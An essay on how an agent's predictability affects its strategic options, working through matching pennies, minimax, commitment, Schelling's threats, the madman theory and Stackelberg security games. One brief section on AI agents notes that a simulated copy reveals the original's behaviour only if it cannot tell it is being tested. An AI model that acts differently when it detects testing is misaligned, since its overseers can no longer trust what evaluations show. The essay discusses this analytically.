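# How an Agent's Predictability Shapes Its Strategic Options and Its Exposure to Exploitation

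## What it means to predict another agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. These decision-makers, or agents, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. How well an agent fares depends a good deal on how well others can forecast its behaviour. A striker scores fewer penalties when the goalkeeper knows where the shot will go. A lender who knows that a borrower will repay lends more readily, which benefits both. The question of when predictability hurts an agent and when it helps arises throughout both game theory and decision theory, the study of what it is rational for an agent to choose.

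*Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example to show why predicting an agent differs from predicting a thing. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, rocks sometimes fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. By watching, the traveller might learn that a rock hits one crosser in ten and a cobra bites one in five. Those rates are enough to rank the bridges, because rocks and snakes do not adjust to anyone's plans. The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer on the far bank waits at whichever bridge she expects the fugitive to take. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the fugitive expects her there and starts to prefer the rocky one. But she can follow that reasoning too and wait at the rocky bridge, which gives the fugitive a reason to switch again, and so on without end. The pursuer has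 the same problem, since the fugitive can avoid any bridge that she has a good reason to pick.

### Matching pennies

The simplest game with this loop in it is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. One of them, the Matcher, wins a dollar from the other if the coins match. The Mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ. A payoff table sets out every combination:

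| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The Matcher picks a row and the Mismatcher picks a column. The cell where they cross gives the Matcher's payoff first and the Mismatcher's second. The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses.

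A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as heads. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does, so the Matcher's best response to heads is heads and the Mismatcher's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table the loser could have won by turning the coin over.

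The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a player draws an action. Suppose the Mismatcher shows heads with probability q. The Matcher then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average by showing heads, and 1 − 2q by showing tails. Heads is better if q is above one half, tails is better if q is below one half, and the two are equally good if q is exactly one half. The same calculation works with the roles reversed, so in the game's only equilibrium both players show heads half the time and earn zero on average. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

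In equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the Matcher's prize for a match on heads rises from 1 to 7 and nothing else changes. The Matcher still shows heads half the time, even though a match on heads is now worth more, because the Mismatcher's payoffs are the same and an even split still leaves the Mismatcher with nothing to gain from favoring either side. The Mismatcher now shows heads only one time in five, which gives the Matcher an average of 3/5 from both heads (7 × 1/5 − 4/5) and tails (4/5 − 1/5).

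If the Matcher in the original game can guess the Mismatcher's coin correctly with probability a and copies each guess, it wins a dollar with probability a and loses one with probability 1 − a. It therefore earns an average of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 dollars a round, which is zero at 50% accuracy, 20 cents at 60%, and a dollar at 100%. A Matcher whose guesses are right 40% of the time can do as well as one at 60% by playing the opposite of each guess. A predictor is any agent or device that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. It can profit from a modest edge over chance if the game goes on long enough.

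Such an edge can come from lopsided probabilities. If the Mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time in random order, guessing heads every round is right 60% of the time. A Mismatcher who strictly alternates heads and tails shows each half the time, but still loses every round to anyone who has spotted the pattern. Playing the equilibrium therefore requires both choosing the right probabilities and drawing from them unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests these two abilities separately in language models for this reason.

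### The action, the probabilities and the policy

Predicting an agent can mean several things, including knowing the probability of each action it might take and knowing which action it will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between these two with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him against Alice, and the robot uses a random number generator to pick each action with probability one third. If Alice examines the robot and learns only these probabilities, she gains no advantage, because each of her actions wins, loses and draws equally often against it. If she learns which action the robot is about to take, she can win every round.

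Private randomness, a source of chance whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee, can keep a predictor who knows an agent's probabilities from knowing its action. The timing of the random draw matters. Bob could instead own three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and draw lots to decide which to send. The overall odds are the same as before, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that Alice can now learn the action even from an examination that reveals only the robot's probabilities, because Bob has already drawn the lot by the time she looks.

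Knowing the probabilities is worthless in this example because they are the equilibrium ones. If a robot instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, Alice can always play paper and earn an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 point a round. That is still well short of the full point she would earn by knowing each action in advance. In games where the players share some interests, the probabilities may be all that anyone needs. A lender who knows that a borrower defaults one time in a hundred can price a loan quite well without knowing whether the borrower will default on this one.

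A third thing to predict is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might meet, including situations that never arise. This is close to what game theorists call a strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a predetermined "program of play" covering every possible strategy of the other players. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market where another firm already trades. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the established firm earns 2. If it enters and the established firm gives way, the newcomer earns 2 and the established firm earns 1. If it enters and the established firm starts a price war, both earn 0. A newcomer that predicts a price war stays out, so the prediction benefits the established firm even though the price war never happens. A complete record of the established firm's past conduct might not show that it would respond to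 entry with a price war.

This makes policies harder to learn from observation than actions or frequencies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI system that people have observed in one setting and then move to another. It assumes that the system chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model fits the observed behaviour. The system is *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the observed behaviour rules out at least one decision, because some alternative would be better under every internal model that fits. It is *strongly predictable* if the observed behaviour rules out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be very useful, since a pursuer who can rule out one of three bridges has only two left to watch.

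### Being predicted and being unable to predict

The pursuer may foresee what the fugitive at the river will choose, and the fugitive cannot foresee the pursuer's choice. An agent can have either of these problems without the other, though people tend to discuss them together. Anyone can use a chess program's public code to predict its moves, even if the program also forecasts its opponents well. A tourist in an unfamiliar city may be unable to make sense of the traffic, even though none of the drivers is interested in predicting what the tourist will do.

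In matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin can't be predicted and earns zero on average whatever the other does, so there is no need to guess the opponent's moves. But the player also earns zero on average against a predictable opponent. If the Mismatcher always shows heads, a Matcher who noticed would win a dollar every round, while one who keeps flipping gains nothing on average. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) notes that randomising one's own moves can be easy, while recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. A player who acts on a suspected pattern also has to stop flipping the coin, and so becomes easier to predict. A cunning opponent could show heads for twenty rounds, losing a dollar each time, then switch to tails when the stakes go up.

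### Three kinds of harm

Arguments about predictability often end with the warning that some type of agent will lose out. This warning can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

One is exploitation, which in the strict sense means gaining at an agent's expense through a scheme that the agent enters voluntarily, although it could have walked away with no loss. A Mismatcher who chooses to play against a 60% predictor is exploited in this sense, and loses 20 cents on average in the first round. The pursuer outguesses the fugitive but does not exploit them, because the fugitive did not have the option of staying safely at home.

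An agent may be exploited only once, because it then quits or changes strategy. Repeating a loss indefinitely is a separate failing, mostly a failure to learn. A thousand rounds at 20 cents each cost $200 on average, and very little of that comes from the first bet. Repeated losses can also occur without an exploiter, as when a commuter takes the same jammed road every morning despite a clear one beside it.

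A trap is a state from which no later action can recover most of what was lost. Losing $100 may be a trap if the money was the entry fee for everything worthwhile that came after, whereas losing $10,000 is not a trap if the person can earn it back. Small repeated losses can lead into a trap. A player who starts with $100 and bets $1 a round against the 60% predictor runs out of money after 500 rounds on average. An agent can also fall into a trap on its first move and without an adversary, as when a falling rock kills a traveller.

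A proof about one form of exploitation does not necessarily apply to another. For example, proving that a predictor can take money from an agent once does not show that it can do so twice. Similarly, a guarantee that an agent's average loss shrinks towards zero over many rounds does not protect the agent from a first move that ends the game.

### Why AI agents sharpen the question

Predicting a person means guessing from reputation, past conduct and facial expression. A program's behaviour follows from its source code and inputs, so one can predict it more directly, by reasoning about the code or by running a copy in the situation of interest. Both methods take effort, and either can fail. If the program draws on private randomness, a copy may reveal only its probabilities. A copy is also a good guide to the original only if it cannot tell that it is being tested, or cannot act on that knowledge.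 *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) makes this assumption in studying games where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another. This ability helps both players in some games and harms both in others.

Access also comes in degrees. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview of the field for mathematicians, describes a source-code model in which programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. Most commercial systems are far less transparent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, or may know only which family of models it belongs to. They represent this partial knowledge as a probability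 distribution over the programs that the opponent might be. The distribution can range from identifying the exact program to carrying no information about the opponent.

Copying can make an AI agent easier to exploit even when nobody inspects it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A poker player's tell exposes only that player, but an opponent who learns a weakness in one instance of a model may, as Foster suggests, be able to use it against the others. AI agents may also make predictions themselves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises for economists the possibilities that agents choose their moves by reading each other's source code or by predicting each other's play.

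### Five views

Views on predictability fall roughly into five camps, though some people belong to more than one. Some hold that an agent with rivals should keep its choices unpredictable, since a rival can exploit anything it foresees. Others stress the benefits of being predictable, above all that others will believe the agent's promises and threats. Causal decision theorists hold that the present choice cannot change a prediction already made. They apply this even to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box or left it empty depending on what it expected the agent to choose. On the policy view, an agent should evaluate the whole rule by which it decides, including how that rule affects those who predict the agent. Defenders of the worst-case view assume that the agent cannot predict its opponents, and look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result.

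## The case for being unpredictable

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player in a zero-sum game can choose a mixed strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. This result was the basis for *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), his book with Oskar Morgenstern, which established game theory as a field. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, quotes von Neumann's recollection that without the 1928 result "there could be no theory of games on these bases".

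The argument for mixing starts by supposing that someone has written a complete theory of rational play. Opponents could read it too, so they would know the strategy of any player who followed it. The theory could therefore recommend only strategies that still work when the opponent knows them. In matching pennies, this rules out both heads and tails, because an opponent who knows which one a player will choose can always win.

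Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the cost of discovery by comparing two altered versions of a game. In one, the player must reveal its strategy before the opponent chooses. In the other, the opponent must reveal first. If the players of matching pennies can use only pure strategies, the Matcher loses a dollar in the first version and wins a dollar in the second. The minimax theorem states that this gap vanishes once players can mix, in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

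max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

Here x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, and u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff. On the left, the first player reveals x and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent reveals y and the first player picks the best reply. Both sides equal v, the value of the game. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v without knowing anything about the opponent's habits or intelligence, and a good enough opponent can keep the first player from averaging more.

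### A mix that survives discovery

Suppose a striker taking a penalty shoots better to one side than to the other, and the chance of a goal is as follows:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Striker shoots left** | 50% | 90% |
| **Striker shoots right** | 80% | 20% |

Once goalkeepers learn the pattern, a striker who always shoots left will score 50% of the time, and one who always shoots right will score 20% of the time. If the striker shoots left with probability p, the chance of a goal is 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p when the goalkeeper dives left, and 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p when the goalkeeper dives right. As p increases, the first probability falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.6. The striker then scores 62% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Similarly, a goalkeeper who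 dives left 70% of the time holds any striker to 62%, even if the striker knows this.

Schelling also describes the mix as a strategy "halfway between" two pure ones. A striker without a random device can choose only p = 0 or p = 1, and the best value lies between them.

Like Bob's robot in rock-paper-scissors, the striker is safe even if the opponent knows the odds, as long as the opponent doesn't know the outcome of each random choice. If the goalkeeper can read the direction of each shot from the run-up, the 60:40 striker scores only 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% of the time and would do better to always shoot left. Schelling therefore warns that the adversary must not see the mechanism that makes the choice, any record of the choice, or any preparations that follow from it.

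Random choice is also useful outside sport. Foster cites shops that time their sales at random so that rivals and shoppers cannot predict prices, and tax authorities that audit at random to deter evasion. Schelling adds arms control, where inspecting a random sample can show whether a country is complying without revealing enough about its forces to help a surprise attack. The opponent does not need a motive. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) describes how computer scientists who want a program to work in an unpredictable environment treat that environment as the other player in a zero-sum game and look for a strategy that works against anything it might do.

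### Why the opponent's payoffs set the odds

When the Matcher's prize for heads rose from 1 to 7, only the Mismatcher's odds changed. A game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied in 2001 shows the general rule. In this asymmetric version of matching pennies, Row's payoff comes first in each cell and k is any number above 1:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
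| **Row: Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let Row play Top with probability p. Column then earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. Column will mix only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 1/2. Now let Column play Left with probability q. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, while Column plays Left half the time when k = 2 and one time in eight when k = 8.

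If Row leaned towards Top to chase a bigger prize, Column would always go Right, and Row would earn 1 from Top and never win the prize. As k rises, Column has to play Left less often, because otherwise Top would be the better choice for Row and Column would want to switch to Right. A higher k raises Row's equilibrium payoff, which is 2 − 1/k, through this change in Column's behaviour. People and language models in this game often play Top far more than half the time when k is high.

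The equilibrium mix does not always guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. When k = 2, the payoffs in every cell add up to 3, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and Row's even split guarantees an average of 1.5. When k = 8, Row expects 1.875 in equilibrium, but an even split still guarantees only 1.5. Row gets 1.5 if Column always goes Right, and Column loses nothing by doing so. Row could guarantee 1.875 by playing Top one time in eight, but a Column player who expected that would always go Left, and then Row would want to play Top. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler drew attention to this conflict in 1972. Von Neumann's guarantee holds for zero-sum games, and a player who follows the equilibrium in other games may be relying on the opponent to follow it too.

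### If both actions pay the same, why flip a coin?

In equilibrium, Row earns the same from Top, Bottom, or any mix of the two, so Row seems to have no reason to prefer the even split, or to randomise at all.

The natural reply for zero-sum games is that the player is indifferent only while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium. When the goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time, the striker scores 62% of the time from either side. If the striker therefore always shoots left, the goalkeeper has a reason to dive left every time, which would lower the scoring rate to 50%. Randomising protects the striker against that change. This seems right to me for repeated play or for an opponent who may see through the striker's reasoning, but much less convincing for a single shot against a goalkeeper who cannot.

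John Harsanyi offered a different reply in 1973, now called purification. Real players never know each other's payoffs exactly. Suppose that in the game above, with k = 4 and payoffs in dollars, Row gets a small private bonus for playing Top, equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 cents, and Column gets a similar bonus for playing Left. Each knows only its own bonus. For almost every bonus it might draw, each player has a single best action, so neither needs to randomize. But because neither can see the other's bonus, Column expects Row to choose Top with a probability of about 52.5%, and Row expects Column to choose Left with a probability of about 25.1%. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, these probabilities approach the equilibrium values of 1/2 and 1/4.

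Purification explains how equilibrium frequencies could arise among people who never deliberately randomise. It is less reassuring for an agent facing a good predictor, because anyone who learned Row's bonus could work out Row's action. Row stays unpredictable only while the private circumstances that replace the coin flip stay hidden.

Aumann and others go further and interpret a mixed strategy as a description of what the opponent believes. On this reading, "Top with probability 1/2" means that Column thinks there is a 50% chance Row will play Top, even if Row has already decided. The indifference puzzle then disappears, since no one has to randomise. But an agent that wants to keep its opponent unsure still needs a way to do so, and a private random draw is the most dependable way when the opponent can study the agent's habits or code.

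### Weak opponents and open games

The striker's safe mix does no better against a predictable opponent than against any other, just as the Matcher's fair coin still wins nothing on average. If a goalkeeper always dives left, a striker who shoots right scores 80% of the time, but the 60:40 mix still scores only 62%. A striker who suspects such a habit can compromise by moving to an even split, which scores 65% if the suspicion is correct and 55% if the goalkeeper has started diving right. The even split beats the 60:40 mix only if the goalkeeper dives left more than 70% of the time, so the striker needs fairly good evidence before switching.

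A safe mix profits from some mistakes. In poker, a player using the equilibrium strategy wins the pot when an opponent folds an unbeatable hand, even without having noticed any pattern in the opponent's play. But the safe player misses the profit available from opponents who choose among reasonable actions in the wrong proportions.

Randomising is unnecessary in some other games, such as chess, where players take turns and see every move. One can in principle work backwards from the final positions, marking each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw under best play. This gives each side a pure strategy that guarantees the value of the game, even against an opponent who has memorised it. Matching pennies is different because the players have to choose before they see each other's coins.

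But the result concerns perfect play, and real chess players fall well short of it. A player who always answers the same opening the same way may lose to an opponent who has prepared for that answer, and a program that makes no random choices can lose the same game twice. Varying the moves can make the flaws in an imperfect strategy harder to find, though it cannot improve on a perfect one.

### Threats that leave something to chance

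Everything so far concerns opponents whose interests clash completely. Schelling argues that when players share some interests, as two nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding war, a player often wants the other side to predict its behaviour correctly. Players in such conflicts can still use chance to make threats that would otherwise be too terrible to believe.

Suppose a rival gains 10 by pressing on with a provocation, loses 100 if disaster follows, and gets 0 by backing down. A threat to cause the disaster deliberately may not deter the rival, because the disaster would hurt the threatener too. But if pressing on sets off the disaster with probability r, whatever anyone then wants, the rival's average payoff from doing so is 10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r. This is 4.5 at a 5% risk, so the rival presses on, but −1 at a 10% risk, so the rival backs down. The threshold is 10/110, or about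 9%. Schelling scales the gain to 1 and calls the loss X, which gives a general threshold of 1/(1 + X).

A threatener does best with the smallest risk of disaster that still deters the rival. A bigger risk would do no extra harm if threats always worked, but they sometimes fail, perhaps because the rival misunderstands or has already gone too far to stop. Suppose one threat in five fails for such reasons, and the threatener gains 10 if the rival backs down, gains nothing if the rival gets away with it, and loses 100 in a disaster. Threatening certain disaster is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, which is worse than making no threat. If a 10% risk is enough to deter the rival, threatening it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 6.

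An uncertain threat works only if the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. If a leader announces "we may or may not retaliate" but keeps a free choice, the rival may guess that the leader will prefer not to when the time comes. Schelling compares a believable threat to rocking a boat. Few passengers would believe a companion who threatened to drown them both, but they might well give way to one who had started rocking the boat and could not be sure of keeping it upright. He calls deliberately creating such a shared risk brinkmanship, and describes the brink as a curved slope on which people may slip despite their best efforts. Small military forces can deter even if they would lose a battle, because any fighting raises the chance of a much larger war that neither side wants.

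Schelling's ideal device is a box with a roulette wheel inside that may start a war on any given day and keeps running until the rival complies. At 2% a day, a rival who held out for five days would face a total risk of 9.6%. The owner of the box tells the rival the odds and shows that nobody can switch it off early, so the rival can predict everything about the threat, including what will end it, except the result of each spin. The owner knows no more than the rival about when the box will go off, whereas the striker knows where the ball is going and hides it from the goalkeeper.

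### The madman theory

A leader's own temperament might make his choices unpredictable, as a roulette wheel would. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist, argued in a 1959 lecture that a blackmailer who threatens a ruinous war is more likely to succeed if he is convincingly mad. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the idea from that lecture to Richard Nixon. Nixon told an aide he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war" and called this the madman theory. Ellsberg later said he had meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries.

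Ellsberg distinguished two sorts of madness. One is unpredictability, which leaves opponents thinking there is at least a 1% chance that the blackmailer will do any given thing. By the arithmetic above, a 1% risk deters a rival who stands to gain 10 only if the rival would lose more than 990 in the disaster, so the tactic works only with threats of catastrophe, such as nuclear war. The other is having abnormal payoffs, such as not minding the losses of war, and Ellsberg described a blackmailer of this sort as "perfectly predictable".

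McManus builds on this distinction and adds another, between leaders whose apparent madness covers only some issues and those who seem mad about everything. Case studies illustrate the four combinations:

| | Mad about some issues | Mad about everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculates rationally from extreme preferences** | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| **Does not weigh consequences rationally** | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

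McManus argues that leaders who seem extreme about a single issue bargain best on that issue. If that is correct, the most useful kind of madness has little to do with being unpredictable, because opponents know what such a leader wants and how far he will go to get it. Four cases are too few to establish this, and McManus acknowledges that other factors also affected the outcome of each crisis.

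Broader evidence on reputations for madness is mostly unfavourable. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, McManus ran the first large statistical test, using news reports to measure how mad each leader appeared to others. Leaders with such reputations were worse at general deterrence, meaning that others challenged them more often, and the reputation rarely helped once a crisis had begun. This correlation is hard to interpret, since leaders whom the press calls mad may differ from others in many ways that also invite challenges.

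Experiments can avoid that problem, and their results are more favorable to the theory. McManus cites psychological studies in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or inconsistent emotions. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness brings limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. Schwartz argues in a Responsible Statecraft article on Donald Trump's tariffs that a leader who loses domestic approval by seeming mad also loses leverage abroad. Survey answers and laboratory bargains are only a rough guide to how governments behave when war is possible, so neither body of evidence settles the matter.

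Judging by past cases, a reputation for madness is hard to acquire. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) recounts how Nixon raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces in 1969 to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to negotiate. The Soviets noticed the alert but could not tell what it meant, and some evidence suggests they connected it with their border conflict with China. McManus told Chakraborty, in *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, that Nixon was too inconsistent for others to believe the act, and that the Soviets considered him their favourite American president to work with. McManus also thinks Vladimir Putin's reputation for madness faded somewhat when he did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

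Seitz and Talmadge see similar problems in Trump's trade policy. Trump retreated from the most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, which showed that he cared about costs. He also gave Canada several different reasons for its tariffs, so Canadian officials could not easily tell which concession would satisfy him. Britain made concessions, but Seitz and Talmadge attribute them to American economic strength.

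If a leader does convince rivals that he is mad, they may doubt that giving in will make them any safer. In the example above, backing down removed the risk. If a 5% risk of disaster remains even after the rival complies, the risk from pressing on must exceed 15/110, or about 14%, before backing down is the better choice. If the danger is the same either way, the rival may as well press on and collect the 10, however high the risk. McManus suggests that such distrust may partly explain why Iran was slow to negotiate with Trump during the 2026 war.

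## The case for being predictable

Threats and promises work by changing what other people expect, so an agent that wants to influence them has to let them foresee at least part of what it will do. Schelling's roulette box, for example, would be useless if the rival misjudged the odds or thought the owner could switch it off.

The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If they choose at the same moment and play the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each goes straight one time in ten and earns −0.1 on average. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gets 1 instead, because the other driver now knows that the car will go straight and does best by swerving.

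A commitment is a strategy that an agent fixes in advance and reveals to the other side, which then responds. Following Schelling, Huck and Müller (1998) say in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that a useful commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must reliably learn of it. In the game of chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by throwing out the steering wheel, but this fails if the driver has a spare wheel under the seat or if thick fog keeps the other driver from seeing the throw.

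### The Stackelberg value

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that a firm can gain by fixing its output before a competitor does, because the competitor then has to adapt. Game theorists now call the player who commits the leader and the player who responds the follower. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the leader's advantage with a small game. Here it is with one point added to each of the leader's payoffs, which come first in each cell:

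| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, Top earns the leader one point more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower can work out that the leader will play Top and so plays Left, which gives the leader 2.

If the leader can commit to Bottom, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. Merely announcing Bottom would not work, because the leader would earn an extra point by switching to Top, and a follower who expected this would play Left. The leader gains by giving up the option of playing Top, even though Top is the better action in both columns.

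A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does better still. Suppose the leader plays Top with probability p. The follower then earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right when p is below one half. When the follower chooses Right, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. A 49% chance of Top gives the leader 3.49. At exactly 50%, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

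The most a player can secure by committing first to a mixed strategy, to which the other side best-responds, is that player's Stackelberg value:

V = max over x of [max over y in BR(x) of u(x, y)]

Here x is the leader's mixed strategy, BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to it, and u is the leader's average payoff. The second "max" means that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the result the highest leader payoff.

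Conitzer describes a quick way to calculate V. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action a best response. Left is a best response when p is at least one half, and the leader's best mix in that range is p = 1, which gives the leader 2. Right is a best response when p is at most one half, and the best mix there is p = 1/2, which gives the leader 3.5. The larger figure is the Stackelberg value. Each step is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. No comparably fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

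Because an even mix leaves the follower tied between Left and Right, a small error about the follower's payoffs can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. If the follower's payoff from Top and Left were 1.05 instead of 1, the follower would slightly prefer Left, and the leader would get only 1.5, less than the 2 it could get by always playing Top. A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs should leave a margin by playing Top less than half the time. Playing Top 45% of the time earns the leader 3.45, and the follower still chooses Right as long as its payoff from Top and Left is below about 1.22.

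### Why a mixed commitment does no harm

Committing to a pure strategy can be a terrible idea. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces "rock" in advance and sticks to it will lose to an opponent who plays paper. But in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that when the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

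In Conitzer's explanation, the leader commits to its own strategy from its favourite Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if the follower picks the best response that suits the leader most, the leader does at least as well as in the equilibrium. If the follower may break ties differently, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, but von Stengel and Zamir show that this range compares favourably with the range of Nash payoffs.

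They prove the same for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither has a reason to disobey. The best correlated equilibrium for the leader maximises the leader's payoff, provided both players are willing to obey. If the leader can commit, only the follower needs to be willing, and removing the other condition cannot lower the leader's maximum payoff.

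In zero-sum games the Stackelberg value equals von Neumann's value v, so commitment neither helps nor hurts. The striker loses nothing by publishing the 60:40 odds. Advocates of predictability and advocates of unpredictability therefore agree about these games, and disagree only about games where the players' interests overlap.

The theorem compares a leader's payoff with what the same player would get in a simultaneous game, and the follower may do worse when the leader commits. In the example above, the follower gets 1 in simultaneous play, 1 if the leader commits to Bottom, and only 0.5 if the leader commits to an even mix. Promises are often better for both sides. If a borrower can commit to repaying a lender, perhaps by handing over collateral, both gain. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that someone who wants others to trust an AI agent might design it to be easy to understand, or even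 subsidise the cost of examining it.

### Public odds and secret draws

A leader who commits to a mixed strategy has to reveal the probabilities but hide the outcome. If the leader in the example above chose between Top and Bottom with a fair coin and the follower saw the result, the follower would go Left after Top and Right after Bottom, and the leader would average 2.5 instead of 3.5. Conitzer points out that choosing at random which pure strategy to reveal can never beat revealing the best one.

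Security patrols put this into practice. Conitzer cites systems that planned security at Los Angeles airport and patrols for the US Coast Guard. Attackers can watch a site for weeks and learn how often guards visit each part of it, but if a random draw decides each day's patrol, they cannot predict where the guards will be tomorrow.

Suppose one patrol guards two terminals. An attacker who strikes an unguarded terminal gains 3 at terminal A or 1 at terminal B, while the airport loses 5 at A or 1 at B. If the terminal is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything. When the attacker cannot observe how often each terminal is guarded, the equilibrium has the patrol at A 75% of the time and the attacker striking A one time in six, and the airport loses 0.83 on average. If the airport instead guards A 76% of the time and lets the attacker find this out, striking A is worth 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 to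 the attacker and striking B is worth 0.76. The attacker therefore chooses B, and the airport's average loss falls to 0.76 because its predictability has steered the attacker to the less damaging target. If the daily schedule leaks, however, the attacker always strikes the unguarded terminal, and the average loss rises to 1.96.

The frequencies barely differ between the two cases, and a theorem Conitzer reports explains why. In a broad class of security games, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so a defender who doesn't know whether attackers have been watching can use the same patrol plan either way.

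### When the better predictor gets less

Predictability can give an agent an advantage over a far better reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game that Slepnev devised in 2011, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes it in full. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The program can simulate the human completely, and it follows updateless decision theory, one of the theories on the policy view.

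The human doesn't know in detail how the program works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that if they write 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since it would get nothing for writing a larger number. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the program gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

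Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so the players have to settle on one of these divisions. The human decides which one by acting as the leader, and needs no contract or other binding act because being easy to simulate serves as a commitment. Asking for 10 would be riskier, because the program would then get nothing whatever number it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

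Being predictable can help even when the predictor is sometimes wrong. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers must add up to 3 or less, and each player effectively chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 guarantees $1, while writing 2 earns $2 only if the other player predicts it and writes 1. Writing 2 therefore earns more on average whenever that player predicts correctly more than half the time.

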